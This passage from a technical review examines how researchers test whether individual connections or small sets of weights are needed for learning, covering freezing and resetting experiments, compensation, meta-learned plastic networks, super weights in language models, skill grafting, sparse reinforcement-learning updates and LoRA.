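If freezing a connection before learning has no lasting effect, the network can learn without changing that connection. A network trained without freezing may still rely on the change, which a researcher can test by resetting the connection to its original value after learning.

| Freezing before learning | Resetting after learning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | Harm | The finished network uses the change, but other connections can replace it if they learn without it |
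| No lasting effect | No effect | The change is irrelevant, or another change duplicates it |
| Lasting harm | Harm | The finished network uses the change, and the others could not replace it |
| Lasting harm | No effect | The change helped other connections learn, or a duplicate now covers for it |

The first row is the typical sign of compensation, which an estimate made from the untouched network can miss. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that freezing a layer lowers a bound on how much the model's predictions change, provided that the updates to all the other layers stay the same, but under compensation those updates change. Aguilar's results are another reason for caution. With other contributions held fixed, freezing attention should have removed 43% of the squared disturbance to the frozen units, but it reduced the loss of old abilities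 by 57%. The two percentages measure different things, though the larger effect is consistent with later layers also changing less.

Measuring **performance over time** helps distinguish compensation from irrelevance. In the two-connection example, the gap between the frozen and untouched networks widens to 0.19 after two steps and narrows to 0.03 by the tenth. Freezing an irrelevant connection would produce no gap at any point. The researcher has to measure often enough to catch the gap, because other parts of a network can take over quickly. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), models regained their performance within a few passes through the data after researchers removed important units, a more severe intervention than freezing.

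Freezing a connection at several points in training shows how much of the change other connections still have to supply at each point. Freezing connection 1 at the start makes connection 2 grow by an extra 0.3. Freezing it after one step of learning reduces that extra growth to 0.15, and freezing it after four steps reduces it to about 0.02. In larger networks, the order of learning also matters. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) froze some layers until step 300 and found that the query and key weights learned nothing useful until a particular output matrix had learned its associations. Freezing that matrix from the start would therefore also block learning in the query and key weights, but freezing it later might have little effect.

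Unfreezing the connection can show whether the substitute lasts. When Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers before about step 125 and then unfroze them, the attention layers stayed ahead of them and improved further. When the freeze began later, the recurrent layers took over the task again after they were unfrozen.

**The changes in other connections** may show where the compensation happened. For each connection k, the researcher subtracts its learned change in the untouched network from its learned change in the frozen copy:

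extra change in k = d_k (frozen copy) − d_k (untouched network)

For connection 2 in the example, this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. In a real network, the compensation may be too spread out to see. If 100 connections into the same unit, all with the same sending activity, share a missing change of 0.2 equally, each grows by only 0.002. Two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to compensation, so the researcher should compare the extra changes with those that follow freezing similar connections.

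A large extra change is only a clue that a connection is substituting for the frozen one. To test this, the researcher freezes the suspected substitutes together with the original connection and checks whether the behaviour now fails. Neuroscientists used the same logic to study PKMζ, an enzyme thought to maintain LTP and long-term memory. Mice without it still had LTP in the hippocampus and could remember locations, which cast doubt on its importance. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory*, proposed that a related enzyme, PKCι/λ, was compensating. *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* reports that PKCι/λ levels stayed raised in mice lacking PKMζ. Removing both enzymes eliminated the late phase of LTP and long-term spatial memory but left short-term memory intact. Because these enzymes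 act at many synapses, the experiment supports the method rather than any claim about single connections.

**The activity reaching the frozen connection** shows whether its role has changed. The researcher can run the same inputs through the network before and after learning and compare the product of the frozen weight and the sending unit's activity. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) introduced a training program that can hold chosen activities at set values throughout learning. Holding the sending unit's activity at its original value for each input would stop the network from compensating through the frozen connection the way it did when the hidden weight rose from 0.5 to 1.25. In a gated plastic network, the researcher can also replay the gate values from the run without the freeze. If the extra changes elsewhere then disappear, they depended on the freeze altering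 the gate.

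## What has been learned from analysing self-modifying networks

Freezing one connection reveals little if many others hold part of the same learned change or can take over its role. Three detailed analyses of meta-learned plastic networks suggest this is often true. None was designed to find critical connections, but together they located learning in a small block of connections, at two moments in a trial, and in two layers.

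### How few plastic connections are enough

Miconi's evolved network of 70 units offers no obvious candidates for a single-connection test. Evolution started with every plasticity coefficient at 0.5. After 1,000 generations, the coefficients varied widely, but their median in one representative run was still 0.47, so evolution had redistributed plasticity among the connections without raising its typical level. Miconi saw no rows or columns of high values in the coefficient matrix, which would have appeared if plasticity had gathered around a few units. The connections of the input and output units looked like all the others. Neither the base weights nor the learned plastic weights had any obvious structure.

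He also restricted which connections could be plastic and evolved new networks each time.

| Connections that could be plastic | Tasks used in evolution | Withheld task |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,900 | Learned | Learned |
| The 100 among ten units | Learned | Learned, but less efficiently and with more noise |
| Only those between the two response units | Not reported | No better than chance |
| None | Not learned | Not learned |
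| None, with about twice as many units | Not learned | Not learned |

The networks without plasticity failed even though Miconi gave them an easier withheld task than the usual same-or-different one. The answer to the easier task is "no" only if both signals are 1.

The result with ten units is evidence against the idea that plasticity helped simply by adding thousands of places to store information. By Miconi's count, that network had 175 quantities that could carry information through a lifetime, not many more than the 150 in the larger network without plasticity. He suggests that the networks without plasticity failed because the same activity had to hold the current signals within a trial and store information about the task across 400 trials.

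Plasticity alone wasn't enough either. When Miconi replaced evolution with one very long lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks, the network's performance on the withheld task stayed at chance. The learning rule needed evolved base weights and coefficients to work.

### Why evolving without plasticity is not a freeze

When networks evolve without plasticity, evolution can search for base weights that don't need it. In a finished network that evolved with plasticity, the base weights are already adapted to work with plastic weights.

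Failing to evolve a network that learns the tasks without plasticity is more informative about the finished network than succeeding would be. Setting all the finished network's plasticity coefficients to zero gives a network without plasticity, which evolution could in principle have found. Since evolution found no such network that could learn the tasks, the finished one would probably fail too with its coefficients at zero. If evolution had succeeded, that would have shown only that some network could learn the tasks without plasticity, and the finished network might still have depended on its own.

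The success with ten units therefore shows only that some network can work with 100 plastic connections. The fully plastic network may need many of its other 4,800. Miconi picked the last ten units in numerical order, which included the two response units, so we have little reason to expect that the fully plastic network concentrated its learning there.

The restricted network would, however, suit single-connection tests. Its 100 plastic connections form only 4,950 pairs, so freezing every pair would take about as many steps as freezing the full network's connections one at a time. A researcher could check directly for redundancy between any two connections.

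Miconi also looked at when learning affected the network's activity. He tried to read the correct answer from the activity at one moment in a trial, using patterns from another moment. If this works, the network represents the answer in a stable form across that interval. After evolution, the activity contained the answer, and over a lifetime of learning its form became more stable around the response period, from 500 to 700 milliseconds into each trial. The learned changes may therefore help to keep the representation stable while the network responds. But the method detects information in the activity of the whole network, so it cannot identify which connections produced that information or whether the response units use it.

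### Two moments of learning in one trial

In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2025), Miconi and Kay made each trial as short as possible, which let them separate the effects of learning at different moments. Their network has 200 units and 40,000 plastic connections, and learns the order of eight items, A to H, from neighbouring pairs. Each trial has four time steps. Two items appear at step 1, the network chooses at step 2, the reward arrives at step 3, and step 4 is a delay. Miconi and Kay cleared the units' activity at the start of each trial, so only the plastic weights carried information from one trial to the next.

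The eligibility trace in these networks fades almost completely after one step, which gives a simple approximation for the change in a plastic weight:

change in P_ij at step t ≈ m(t) × (total input to unit j at step t − 1) × (activity of unit i at step t − 2)

The change at step 3 therefore links activity from step 1 with activity from step 2, and the change at step 4 links step 2 with step 3. Nothing changes at steps 1 and 2, because there are not yet two earlier steps to link.

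To follow the learning, Miconi and Kay chose episodes in which D and E first appeared together on trial 20. Until then, the network had seen D only as the lowest item of one group and E only as the highest of another, so it always gave the wrong answer. They saved the plastic weights at each of the four steps. They then held each saved set fixed, presented every item alone, and measured how closely the resulting activity matched the output weights. This match gives the item's rank, because it is strongly positive for the highest item and strongly negative for the lowest.

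| Step | Gate | Change in the items' ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, items appear | No effect | None |
| 2, network chooses | No effect | None |
| 3, reward arrives | Negative after right and wrong answers alike | Small, and only for D and E |
| 4, delay | Strongly negative after a wrong answer, near zero or positive after a right one | Larger for D and E, and substantial for their neighbours C and F |

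The results were similar when C and D or E and F were the pair that first appeared on trial 20. The method shows when the network learns but not which connections are responsible, since each update can change all 40,000 of them. It also differs from a freezing test because learning proceeded normally up to each step, and the researchers then held copies of the weights fixed only to read out what the network had learned.

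Step 3 has only a small effect on rank, but it also associates each item with its neighbour, so that showing either one later brings back a trace of the other. Step 4 needs this association to correct C and F when D and E are shown. Closing the gate at step 3 on trial 20 alone should leave most of that trial's change in rank intact, because the network stored the links between C and D and between E and F on earlier trials. Closing it at step 3 throughout the episode should keep the network from learning which items are neighbours, and step 4 could then correct only the two items on display.

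### Bringing items back in a different code

The items appear at step 1, but the change at step 4 can draw only on activity from steps 2 and 3. The network must therefore produce some representation of D and E, and of C and F, at step 2, which Miconi and Kay call reinstatement. They first looked for the activity patterns that the items had caused, and found no sign of them after step 1.

This happens because the plasticity coefficients differ between connections. Suppose an item activates two units equally, in the pattern (1, 1), and their connections to a third unit have coefficients of 1 and −1. If the network repeats that pattern during learning, both plastic weights might grow by 0.5, and the item's effect on the third unit would change by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. To change that effect, the network can instead produce the pattern (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the original. The plastic weights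 then change by 0.5 and −0.5, and the item's effect changes by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Miconi and Kay used an optimisation procedure to predict, from the network's actual coefficients, which recoded pattern each item would need. At step 2, they found the predicted patterns for D and E, as well as those for C and F and weaker ones for B and G. The correlation between an item's recoded pattern and its original one was always below 0.1 in absolute value. At step 3, the activity contained a recoded version of the output direction, with a sign that matched the network's choice. The update at step 4 links these patterns and so moves the items up or down in rank.

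Predicting the patterns from the coefficients makes this better evidence than finding a pattern after the fact, but it is still a correlation. A more direct test would be to remove the recoded pattern of C at step 2 and see whether C's rank stops changing. The finding also calls for caution in choosing connections to freeze, because a connection can matter for learning an item even if its sending unit is inactive when the item appears. The unit may be active in the recoded pattern.

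### Why the weaker solution cannot join two lists

Of 30 networks from separate runs of the outer process, two performed clearly worse than the rest. In such networks, the gate responds to the reward at step 3, and the update directly links the displayed items with the network's choice. Miconi and Kay call this solution passive, in contrast to the active one, which reinstates earlier items. The passive solution performs passably on a single list.

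The difference appears when a network has to join two lists. The researchers gave an active network ten trials on A to D, ten on E to H, and four on the linking pair, D and E. It could then compare items from different lists, such as B and G, although the outer process had never trained it on this task. When they showed E and F once in place of the linking pair, the network did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E. It chose E over C, and E ranked high in its own list while C ranked low in the other.

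Suppose the items of each list have ranks of 3, 1, −1 and −3 before linking. A network that learns only about the items on display can raise D and lower E as far as necessary, but C stays at −1 and F at 1, so the network still wrongly chooses F over C. Raising D above C would also spoil the order of the first list. The active solution avoids both problems by moving C up with D and F down with E.

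No single connection accounts for this difference, because the outer process gave the two solutions different base weights and coefficients, although both use the same kind of network and the same learning rule. Comparing them suggests that linking requires the ability to reinstate items that are not on display. To show that a particular active network relies on this ability, a researcher would have to block reinstatement in that network.

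### Dividing the same work between layers

Levine and colleagues allowed plasticity only in chosen layers of their AutoHebb networks, partly to make the networks easier to analyse. Their minimal ordering network has a single set of plastic weights and changes the ranks of only the items it is shown, so it cannot join lists. The simplest network that could join lists had one hidden layer, with plastic connections both into and out of it.

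In the AutoHebb network, the connections into the hidden layer learn which items have appeared together, while the connections out of it, called the readout, learn from how earlier choices turned out. Both sets update at the same moment. When D appears, the hidden layer also produces part of the pattern for C, so an update to the readout changes the network's response to both items. Miconi and Kay's network uses the same connections for both jobs, storing associations at step 3 and correcting ranks at step 4.

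Levine and colleagues could not get a network to link lists with only one set of plastic weights, but they have not proved it impossible. They did prove that one wrong answer on the linking pair is enough to put every item in the right order under idealised conditions, where the items' patterns barely overlap, the network has learned each list perfectly, and the learning rates fall within a certain range. The proof first shows that the update to the readout is sufficient by itself, then that the hidden layer's update doesn't spoil the result.

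The effect of freezing the hidden layer therefore depends on when it is frozen. In the idealised network, freezing it just before the linking trial would do no harm. Freezing the readout at that point would leave even the linking pair in the wrong order, because the hidden layer's update is too small to reverse the answer. But freezing the hidden layer from the beginning should prevent linking, since it would never learn which items belong together. A researcher who froze it only at the end could wrongly conclude that its plasticity was irrelevant to linking.

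### What a minimal network can explain

Levine and colleagues arrived at these accounts in four stages. First, they found the minimal networks by retraining with different depths, different numbers of plastic layers, and coefficients that either were shared or differed between connections. Next, they recorded the weights, the gate and the hidden activity of a network that could do the task. They then replaced messy parts with simple ones, such as a gate that is exactly zero after every correct answer, and either reasoned that the behaviour would survive or retrained the network with the simple part built in. Finally, they worked out mathematically what the simplified network computes.

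This account of the simplified network is exact, but the networks in the main benchmarks have several hidden layers of 200 units and may work differently. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the original gate may behave in ways the idealised one doesn't. For example, when they showed a full network the same pair 100 times in a row, its gate closed gradually over about 20 trials, whereas the idealised gate closes at the first correct answer.

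A feature that trained networks regularly develop may also be unnecessary. In Miconi and Kay's networks, the input weights for the first and second items became near opposites, which let the network subtract one item's rank from the other's. Levine and colleagues saw the same pattern and built it into their idealised networks. But Miconi and Kay obtained similar performance when they held the input weights at random values throughout the outer process.

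To find which components matter, Levine and colleagues compared AutoHebb with related models. All the models below use an outer process. Scores are the share of correct answers on the critical pairs the network had never seen, where guessing gives 0.5. In the grouping task, the network learns that A goes with B and B with C, then has to infer that A and C belong together.

| Model | Hebbian plasticity | Gate | Ordering | Joining lists | Grouping |
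|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb with one gate | Yes | Yes | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.945 |
| 2F-ABCD | Yes | No | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| ANML | No | Yes | 0.702 | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| MAML | No | No | 0.697 | 0.621 | 0.502 |

Levine and colleagues conclude that AutoHebb needs meta-learning, Hebbian plasticity and the gate together to perform consistently. The table supports this for grouping, but the evidence for the gate is weaker in ordering. AutoHebb scores 0.904 ± 0.053 there and 2F-ABCD scores 0.878 ± 0.022, with margins of two standard errors, so the ranges overlap. A version of AutoHebb with two gates did better, at 0.986 ± 0.006. The models also differ in more than the listed components. ANML, for instance, learns by gradient descent and has its own architecture. These comparisons test whole designs, as does evolving a network without plasticity, and Levine and colleagues report no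 test of an individual connection.

### Freezing a moment, a layer or a direction

In the idealised ordering network, freezing one of the 200 plastic connections would seldom prevent learning, because all of them change by the same amount after each wrong answer. Freezing each connection in turn would therefore show the same tiny effect every time, even though the network can't learn without plasticity.

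Levine and colleagues' theory also gives an idea of how many connections could be frozen together. For N random items with d elements each, weights that put them in the right order exist with a probability of at least

(1 − 2^(−d)) × (1 − 2^(1−d)) × … × (1 − 2^(N−2−d))

For eight items with 18 elements each, this probability is over 99.9%. The original items have 100 elements, so a researcher could freeze the connections from 82 elements of each item (164 connections in total). The remaining 36 connections could almost always still hold a correct solution, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the network would find it within its 20 learning trials.

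A better unit for testing this kind of learning may be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes across many connections. In the four-connection example from the first section, the input was (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the learned changes were also +1, −1, +1 and +1. To freeze a direction u, written as a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, the researcher removes the part of each update that lies along it:

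new update = update − (u · update) u

The dot means multiplying the two lists element by element and adding up the products. For the direction of the input, u is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

| What stays frozen | Learned changes that remain | Output when the pair returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1, −1, +1, +1 | +2 (correct) |
| Connection 1 | 0, −1, +1, +1 | +1 (correct) |
| The direction of the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2 (wrong) |
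| A direction at right angles to the input | +1, −1, +1, +1 | +2 (correct) |

Freezing the direction of the input blocks all learning about this pair, while each connection can still change in response to other pairs. However, the test is uninformative if the researcher measures the learned change and then freezes exactly that direction, because learning then has to fail. The researcher should instead predict the direction beforehand and, as a control, freeze random directions in which the unfrozen network changes by a similar amount.

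Researchers could make such predictions from Miconi and Kay's recoded patterns. Miconi and Kay approximate each update as the product of a pattern across the sending units, a pattern across the receiving units, and the gate. After 20 trials with two updates each, about 40 pairs of patterns describe the plastic weights of all 40,000 connections. A researcher could remove C's recoded pattern from the sending side of the update at step 4 and check whether only C keeps its old rank.

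Freezing by time step is even simpler because it only requires setting the gate to zero at one moment. The weights can change at 40 moments in the first 20 trials, so testing every moment takes 40 interventions instead of 40,000. As with a reset, the researcher should measure the effect immediately, with plasticity off. Recording the gate in the untouched network first also helps, because blocking an update has no effect if the gate was already closed.

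Single-connection tests could follow once the broader tests have found an important moment or layer. For example, freezing a connection only at step 4 would still let it store associations at step 3. Any effect on the ranks would then come from its role in correcting them, whereas freezing it for the whole episode would combine the effects of both roles.

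## Single weights and small sets of weights in language models

Testing every connection individually in a large language model would take too long. For a model with 7 billion weights, running a test of 100 prompts, each 100 tokens long, takes about 140 trillion multiplications and additions, or 1.4 seconds on a processor that does 100 trillion per second. Resetting each weight in turn and rerunning the test would take about 310 years on that processor. Freezing each weight in turn and fine-tuning the model, at an hour per run, would take about 800,000 years.

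Researchers therefore test weights they have already picked out. They have strong evidence that cutting a single weight ruins the model. The evidence that changing a small set of weights is enough to produce a behaviour depends on the training method. There is almost no evidence that freezing a small set stops the model from learning the behaviour.

### A weight the whole model needs

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one weight that is essential to Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They measured average accuracy on seven tests and perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

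| Intervention on Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Cut the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Cut the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Cut the super weight but restore its main effect | 50.09% | 721 |

Guessing would average about 29%. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so its size alone doesn't explain the damage.

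The super weight is the connection from one feed-forward unit in the third block to one element of the residual stream. The unit is very active and the weight is large, so their product adds a huge value to the stream. This value stays the same size through the later blocks, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrank the value by 75% and shifted the model's predictions towards common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

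When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge value where it first appears, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy (last row of the table). The true figure may be lower, because the reported scores on two of the seven tests match the untouched model's to two decimal places, which is surprising when perplexity is still above 700.

To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run a single prompt through the model and look for a feed-forward layer where both the input and the output of the last weight matrix have a spike. The positions of the two spikes identify the connection. They remove that connection and repeat the search until the spikes are mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had three super weights or fewer, and none had more than six.

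A model of this kind starts training with small random weights, so cutting a large weight is almost the same as resetting it to its value before training. The finished model clearly relies on how training changed this connection. But the experiment can't show whether another connection would have taken on the same role if this one had been frozen from the start.

### Later tests of super weights

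Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the cuts in five models at positions Yu and colleagues had published. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice school science questions, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Weights cut | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
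| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Only the Mistral row gives a result for a single connection. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy even though it could no longer predict text, because the score depends only on which of four given answers the model assigns the highest probability, however low.

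In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues cut the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix and found no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal. However, they changed both the models and the method of selecting weights. Since cutting thousands of the largest weights also had little effect in Llama-7B, the five models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses.

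*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, gives better evidence that some models lack such weights. Wesel searched four mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. All four had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel cut the candidate weights. Wesel suspects that the other models' training spread the work more evenly over the blocks, but hasn't tested this. Some spikes appeared with the original study's prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts, so a single prompt can produce false candidates.

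*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) ranked weights by −(weight × gradient), a first-order estimate of the effect of cutting each weight. In LLaMA3.2-3B, cutting about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the tests, which covered programming, arithmetic and common sense. Cutting the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did less harm.

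Cutting the weights with the most negative scores did as much damage as cutting those with the most positive scores, although a negative score predicts that the cut will reduce the loss. The score evidently identifies sensitive weights but doesn't reliably predict the effect of a full cut. Most of these weights were in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs (2025)* reports that two small Llama models failed only when the researchers silenced every unit in a critical group together, so silencing the units one at a time would not have identified them as critical.

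### Why collapse doesn't locate a behaviour

A model that can't form a sentence can't do arithmetic or translate either. Cutting the super weight lowered the scores on all seven of Yu and colleagues' tests. Similarly, every game needed certain transistors in Jonas and Kording's processor. The super weight is like the relay connection in the earlier example, which every task needed but carried no information about which task the network had learned.

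Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on the science questions by changing only its attention weights, and accuracy rose from 60.65% to 66.88%. The super weights are in feed-forward layers, so fine-tuning did not change them. Resetting them to their earlier values would therefore have no effect, but cutting them would destroy the new skill along with the model's other abilities.

Weakening the weight gradually would be more informative only if one behaviour failed well before others of similar difficulty. Yu and colleagues scaled super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that a modest increase slightly improved average accuracy, which is again a general effect.

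Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, compressed the matrix that contains the super weight of Llama 2 7B. They conclude that restoring this weight is necessary but not sufficient to recover the layer's normal activity. A layer with no super weight was about as hard to restore as this one.

### Grafting a skill onto the original model

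Small sets of learned changes provide better evidence about specific behaviours. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with over 100 million weights, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then copied a small set of the learned changes into the original model, which they call grafting. To choose the set, they started with the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection by gradient descent until the grafted model did the task well. With the larger training sets, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task.

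That percentage somewhat overstates how much of the skill the graft transferred. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a passage answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted one 84.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so the grafted model kept about 91% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing.

Random sets of the same size did much worse, and so did the sets of most-changed weights before the search adjusted them. Both the learned changes and the choice among them therefore matter. But the search uses examples of the task and can pick 8,500 weights out of about 85 million in a huge number of ways, so part of the grafted skill may come from the selection itself. In an untrained digit network, choosing which weights to cut was enough to produce up to 80% accuracy. Running the same search on shuffled learned changes would show how much of the grafted skill comes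 from selection.

Other sets of weights can also learn the task. Each unit has a bias, a trainable number added to its total, and training only the biases gave 87.8% on QNLI. But grafting the biases from a normally fine-tuned model didn't transfer the skill. This means the biases can learn the task when only they are plastic, but fine-tuning all the weights stores the skill elsewhere in the network. Training only the weights in the graft, starting from their original values, gave 87.4%, so that set can learn the task as well as store it.

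Whether a small graft exists depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they fine-tuned with AdamW on a single task, they found no comparably small set that worked unless they penalized the total size of the changes during training. AdamW is the more common choice for language models, so a small graft found after plain gradient descent is weak evidence of how concentrated skills are in most fine-tuned models.

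In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and searched for a separate graft for each. The grafts hardly overlapped. Each one helped its own task and a few similar ones (two of the tasks, for example, both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another). Combining the grafts for a group of tasks retained around 70% of the gains on those tasks without helping unrelated ones. These results are much better evidence of specificity than a general collapse is, because they come from interventions and include other tasks as controls, but they still concern thousands of weights at a time.

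### The weights that reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, can leave most of the model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers left only 6–15% unchanged.

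The main cause seems to be how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. When Mukherjee and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own best answers, about 91% of the weights stayed the same.

Even a small fraction of a model's weights can number in the billions. In one model with 8 billion weights, 18.6% of them, about 1.5 billion, had changed. The count also depends on how the computer stores the numbers. These models use a format called bfloat16, which has so few digits that a stored weight near 0.02 can only move in steps of about 0.00012. Rounding erases much smaller changes.

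Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed in the full run, freezing the rest. With one training method, average accuracy was 41.9%, against 40.3% for full training. With another, PRIME, it was 72.2% against 69.8%. The weights also ended up almost identical to those from full training.

The freeze barely interfered with learning, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the selected set is sufficient. In the PRIME run, 72% of the weights had never received an effective update, and another 8% had received updates that cancelled out. Freezing a weight that wouldn't have moved has no effect, so only freezing that 8% could have made a difference.

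When the researchers repeated training with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance, so some weights are more likely to change than others. But if the two runs learned equally well, each did so without changing about 40% of the weights that the other changed. Training random sets of the same size would test directly whether other sets would do as well.

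### Important weights can be a bad place to learn

Subramanian and colleagues made that comparison on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on the science questions while allowing only selected weights to change.

| What could change | Numbers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| The 100 largest weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| The 4,096 largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
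| The same weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| 4,096 random weights in the feed-forward output matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| A low-rank update of those matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

The researchers call all the selected large weights "super weights", but Yu and colleagues had listed only two in this model, so the result is mostly about large weights. The random set appears to be enough for a modest improvement, though this is based on a single run.

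The researchers conclude that a weight's importance doesn't make it trainable on its own. The experiment supports this only for the one learning rate used in all the runs. At that rate, training the large weights left the model far worse than not training it at all. A rate of zero would have kept accuracy at 60.65%, so a low enough rate would have avoided the collapse and might have allowed some learning.

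Zhou and colleagues reported better results with the opposite choice, updating only the smallest weights during fine-tuning. This left more than 80% of the large weights untouched, improved performance on new examples and reduced forgetting. They explain this with a toy network that had learned to imitate two units and then had to imitate a third. Training its smallest weights recruited a spare unit to imitate the third, while training the weights with the largest gradients disturbed the units already in use. Their method reselects the small weights as training proceeds, so it doesn't identify one fixed set that is enough to learn a new task.

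### Why a rank-one update is not one connection

The last row of the table uses LoRA, a popular method that trains few numbers but changes many connections. In the simplest version, a rank-one update, the developer trains a list a with one number for each sending unit and a list b with one number for each receiving unit. The learned change in the connection from unit i to unit j is

d_ij = a_i × b_j

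Suppose a is (1, 2, −1) and b is (0.1, 0.3).

| Connection from | Change to receiving unit 1 | Change to receiving unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending unit 1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Sending unit 2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Sending unit 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Five trained numbers have changed all six connections. In a matrix with 4,096 sending and 4,096 receiving units, 8,192 trained numbers change 16.8 million connections. A rank-one update changes a single connection only if each list has exactly one nonzero number.

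For sending activities x, the update changes the total of receiving unit j by b_j × (a · x), so it detects one pattern of activity and adds another. If the activities are (1, 1, 0), then a · x is 3 and the total of receiving unit 2 rises by 0.9. Resetting the connection from sending unit 1 removes only 0.3 of that. A behaviour can depend entirely on a rank-one update without depending much on any one connection, so the natural test is to remove the whole update.

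Higher ranks add several such updates together. Subramanian and colleagues' standard version has rank 8 and trains 2.1 million numbers, or 0.16% of OLMo-1B. Training them changes about 268 million connections, roughly a fifth of the model. Subramanian and colleagues also cite TinyLoRA, which can succeed with as few as 13 trained numbers but also spreads its changes over whole layers. So the share of numbers trained is a poor guide to how few connections a behaviour needs.

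### Freezing the largest learned changes

The third claim requires freezing a small set of weights and showing that the model then can't learn the behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues came closest to this test. They fine-tuned a model with LoRA, found the 1,000 positions with the largest learned changes, and trained with those positions frozen. On OLMo-1B, accuracy averaged over three seeds was 62.77% with the freeze and 62.72% without it.

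The experiment is too small to show that the 1,000 changes don't matter. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by only about 2.1 percentage points in these runs, and the results varied between seeds by 0.62. If 0.62 is a standard deviation and the runs were unmatched, the 95% confidence interval for the freeze's effect includes a loss of about two thirds of the gain. On OLMo-7B, normal training in this experiment reached only 65.07%, below the 73.3% the model scored before training, so there was no gain for the freeze to prevent.

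The paper is also unclear about when the freeze happened, describing it once as part of a fresh training run and once as further training of the model that had already learned. In the second case, the frozen positions would have kept their learned changes, and the test would measure only whether further learning required them to change again. LoRA has no separate number for each connection, so the researchers had to freeze whole rows and columns of its trained matrices.

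A related experiment froze the attention updates at the same row and column positions as large feed-forward weights. This made no significant difference over ten seeds. But a position in one matrix has no special relation to the same position in another, so the test provides little evidence about super weights. On OLMo-7B, the frozen and normal versions gave identical predictions for every seed, so it would be worth checking whether the freeze altered the training at all.

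No published experiment appears to show that freezing a handful of weights keeps a language model from learning a particular behaviour. Freezing much larger sets can prevent learning. For example, a model with frozen feed-forward layers failed to memorise a rare sequence. But Aguilar's models still learned about 99% of their new facts with all the attention weights and about a third of the feed-forward weights frozen.

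Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts would be good candidates for such a test. A researcher could freeze the 8,500 weights in a graft, fine-tune the original model again, and compare the result with that of freezing random weights that had changed by similar amounts. Freezing the graft would probably not prevent learning, since training only the biases works almost as well on QNLI as training the whole model. Resetting the same weights after normal fine-tuning might still seriously harm performance.

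They did freeze grafts, but to preserve old skills while a model learned three tasks in turn. Normal training lowered accuracy on the first task, QNLI, from 88.0% to 67.5%, while their method kept it at 86.5%. However, for each test they also reset every weight outside the relevant grafts to its original value. This removes the input drift that can change a frozen weight's role, so the result doesn't show that freezing alone would have preserved the skill.

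### Transformers with plastic weights

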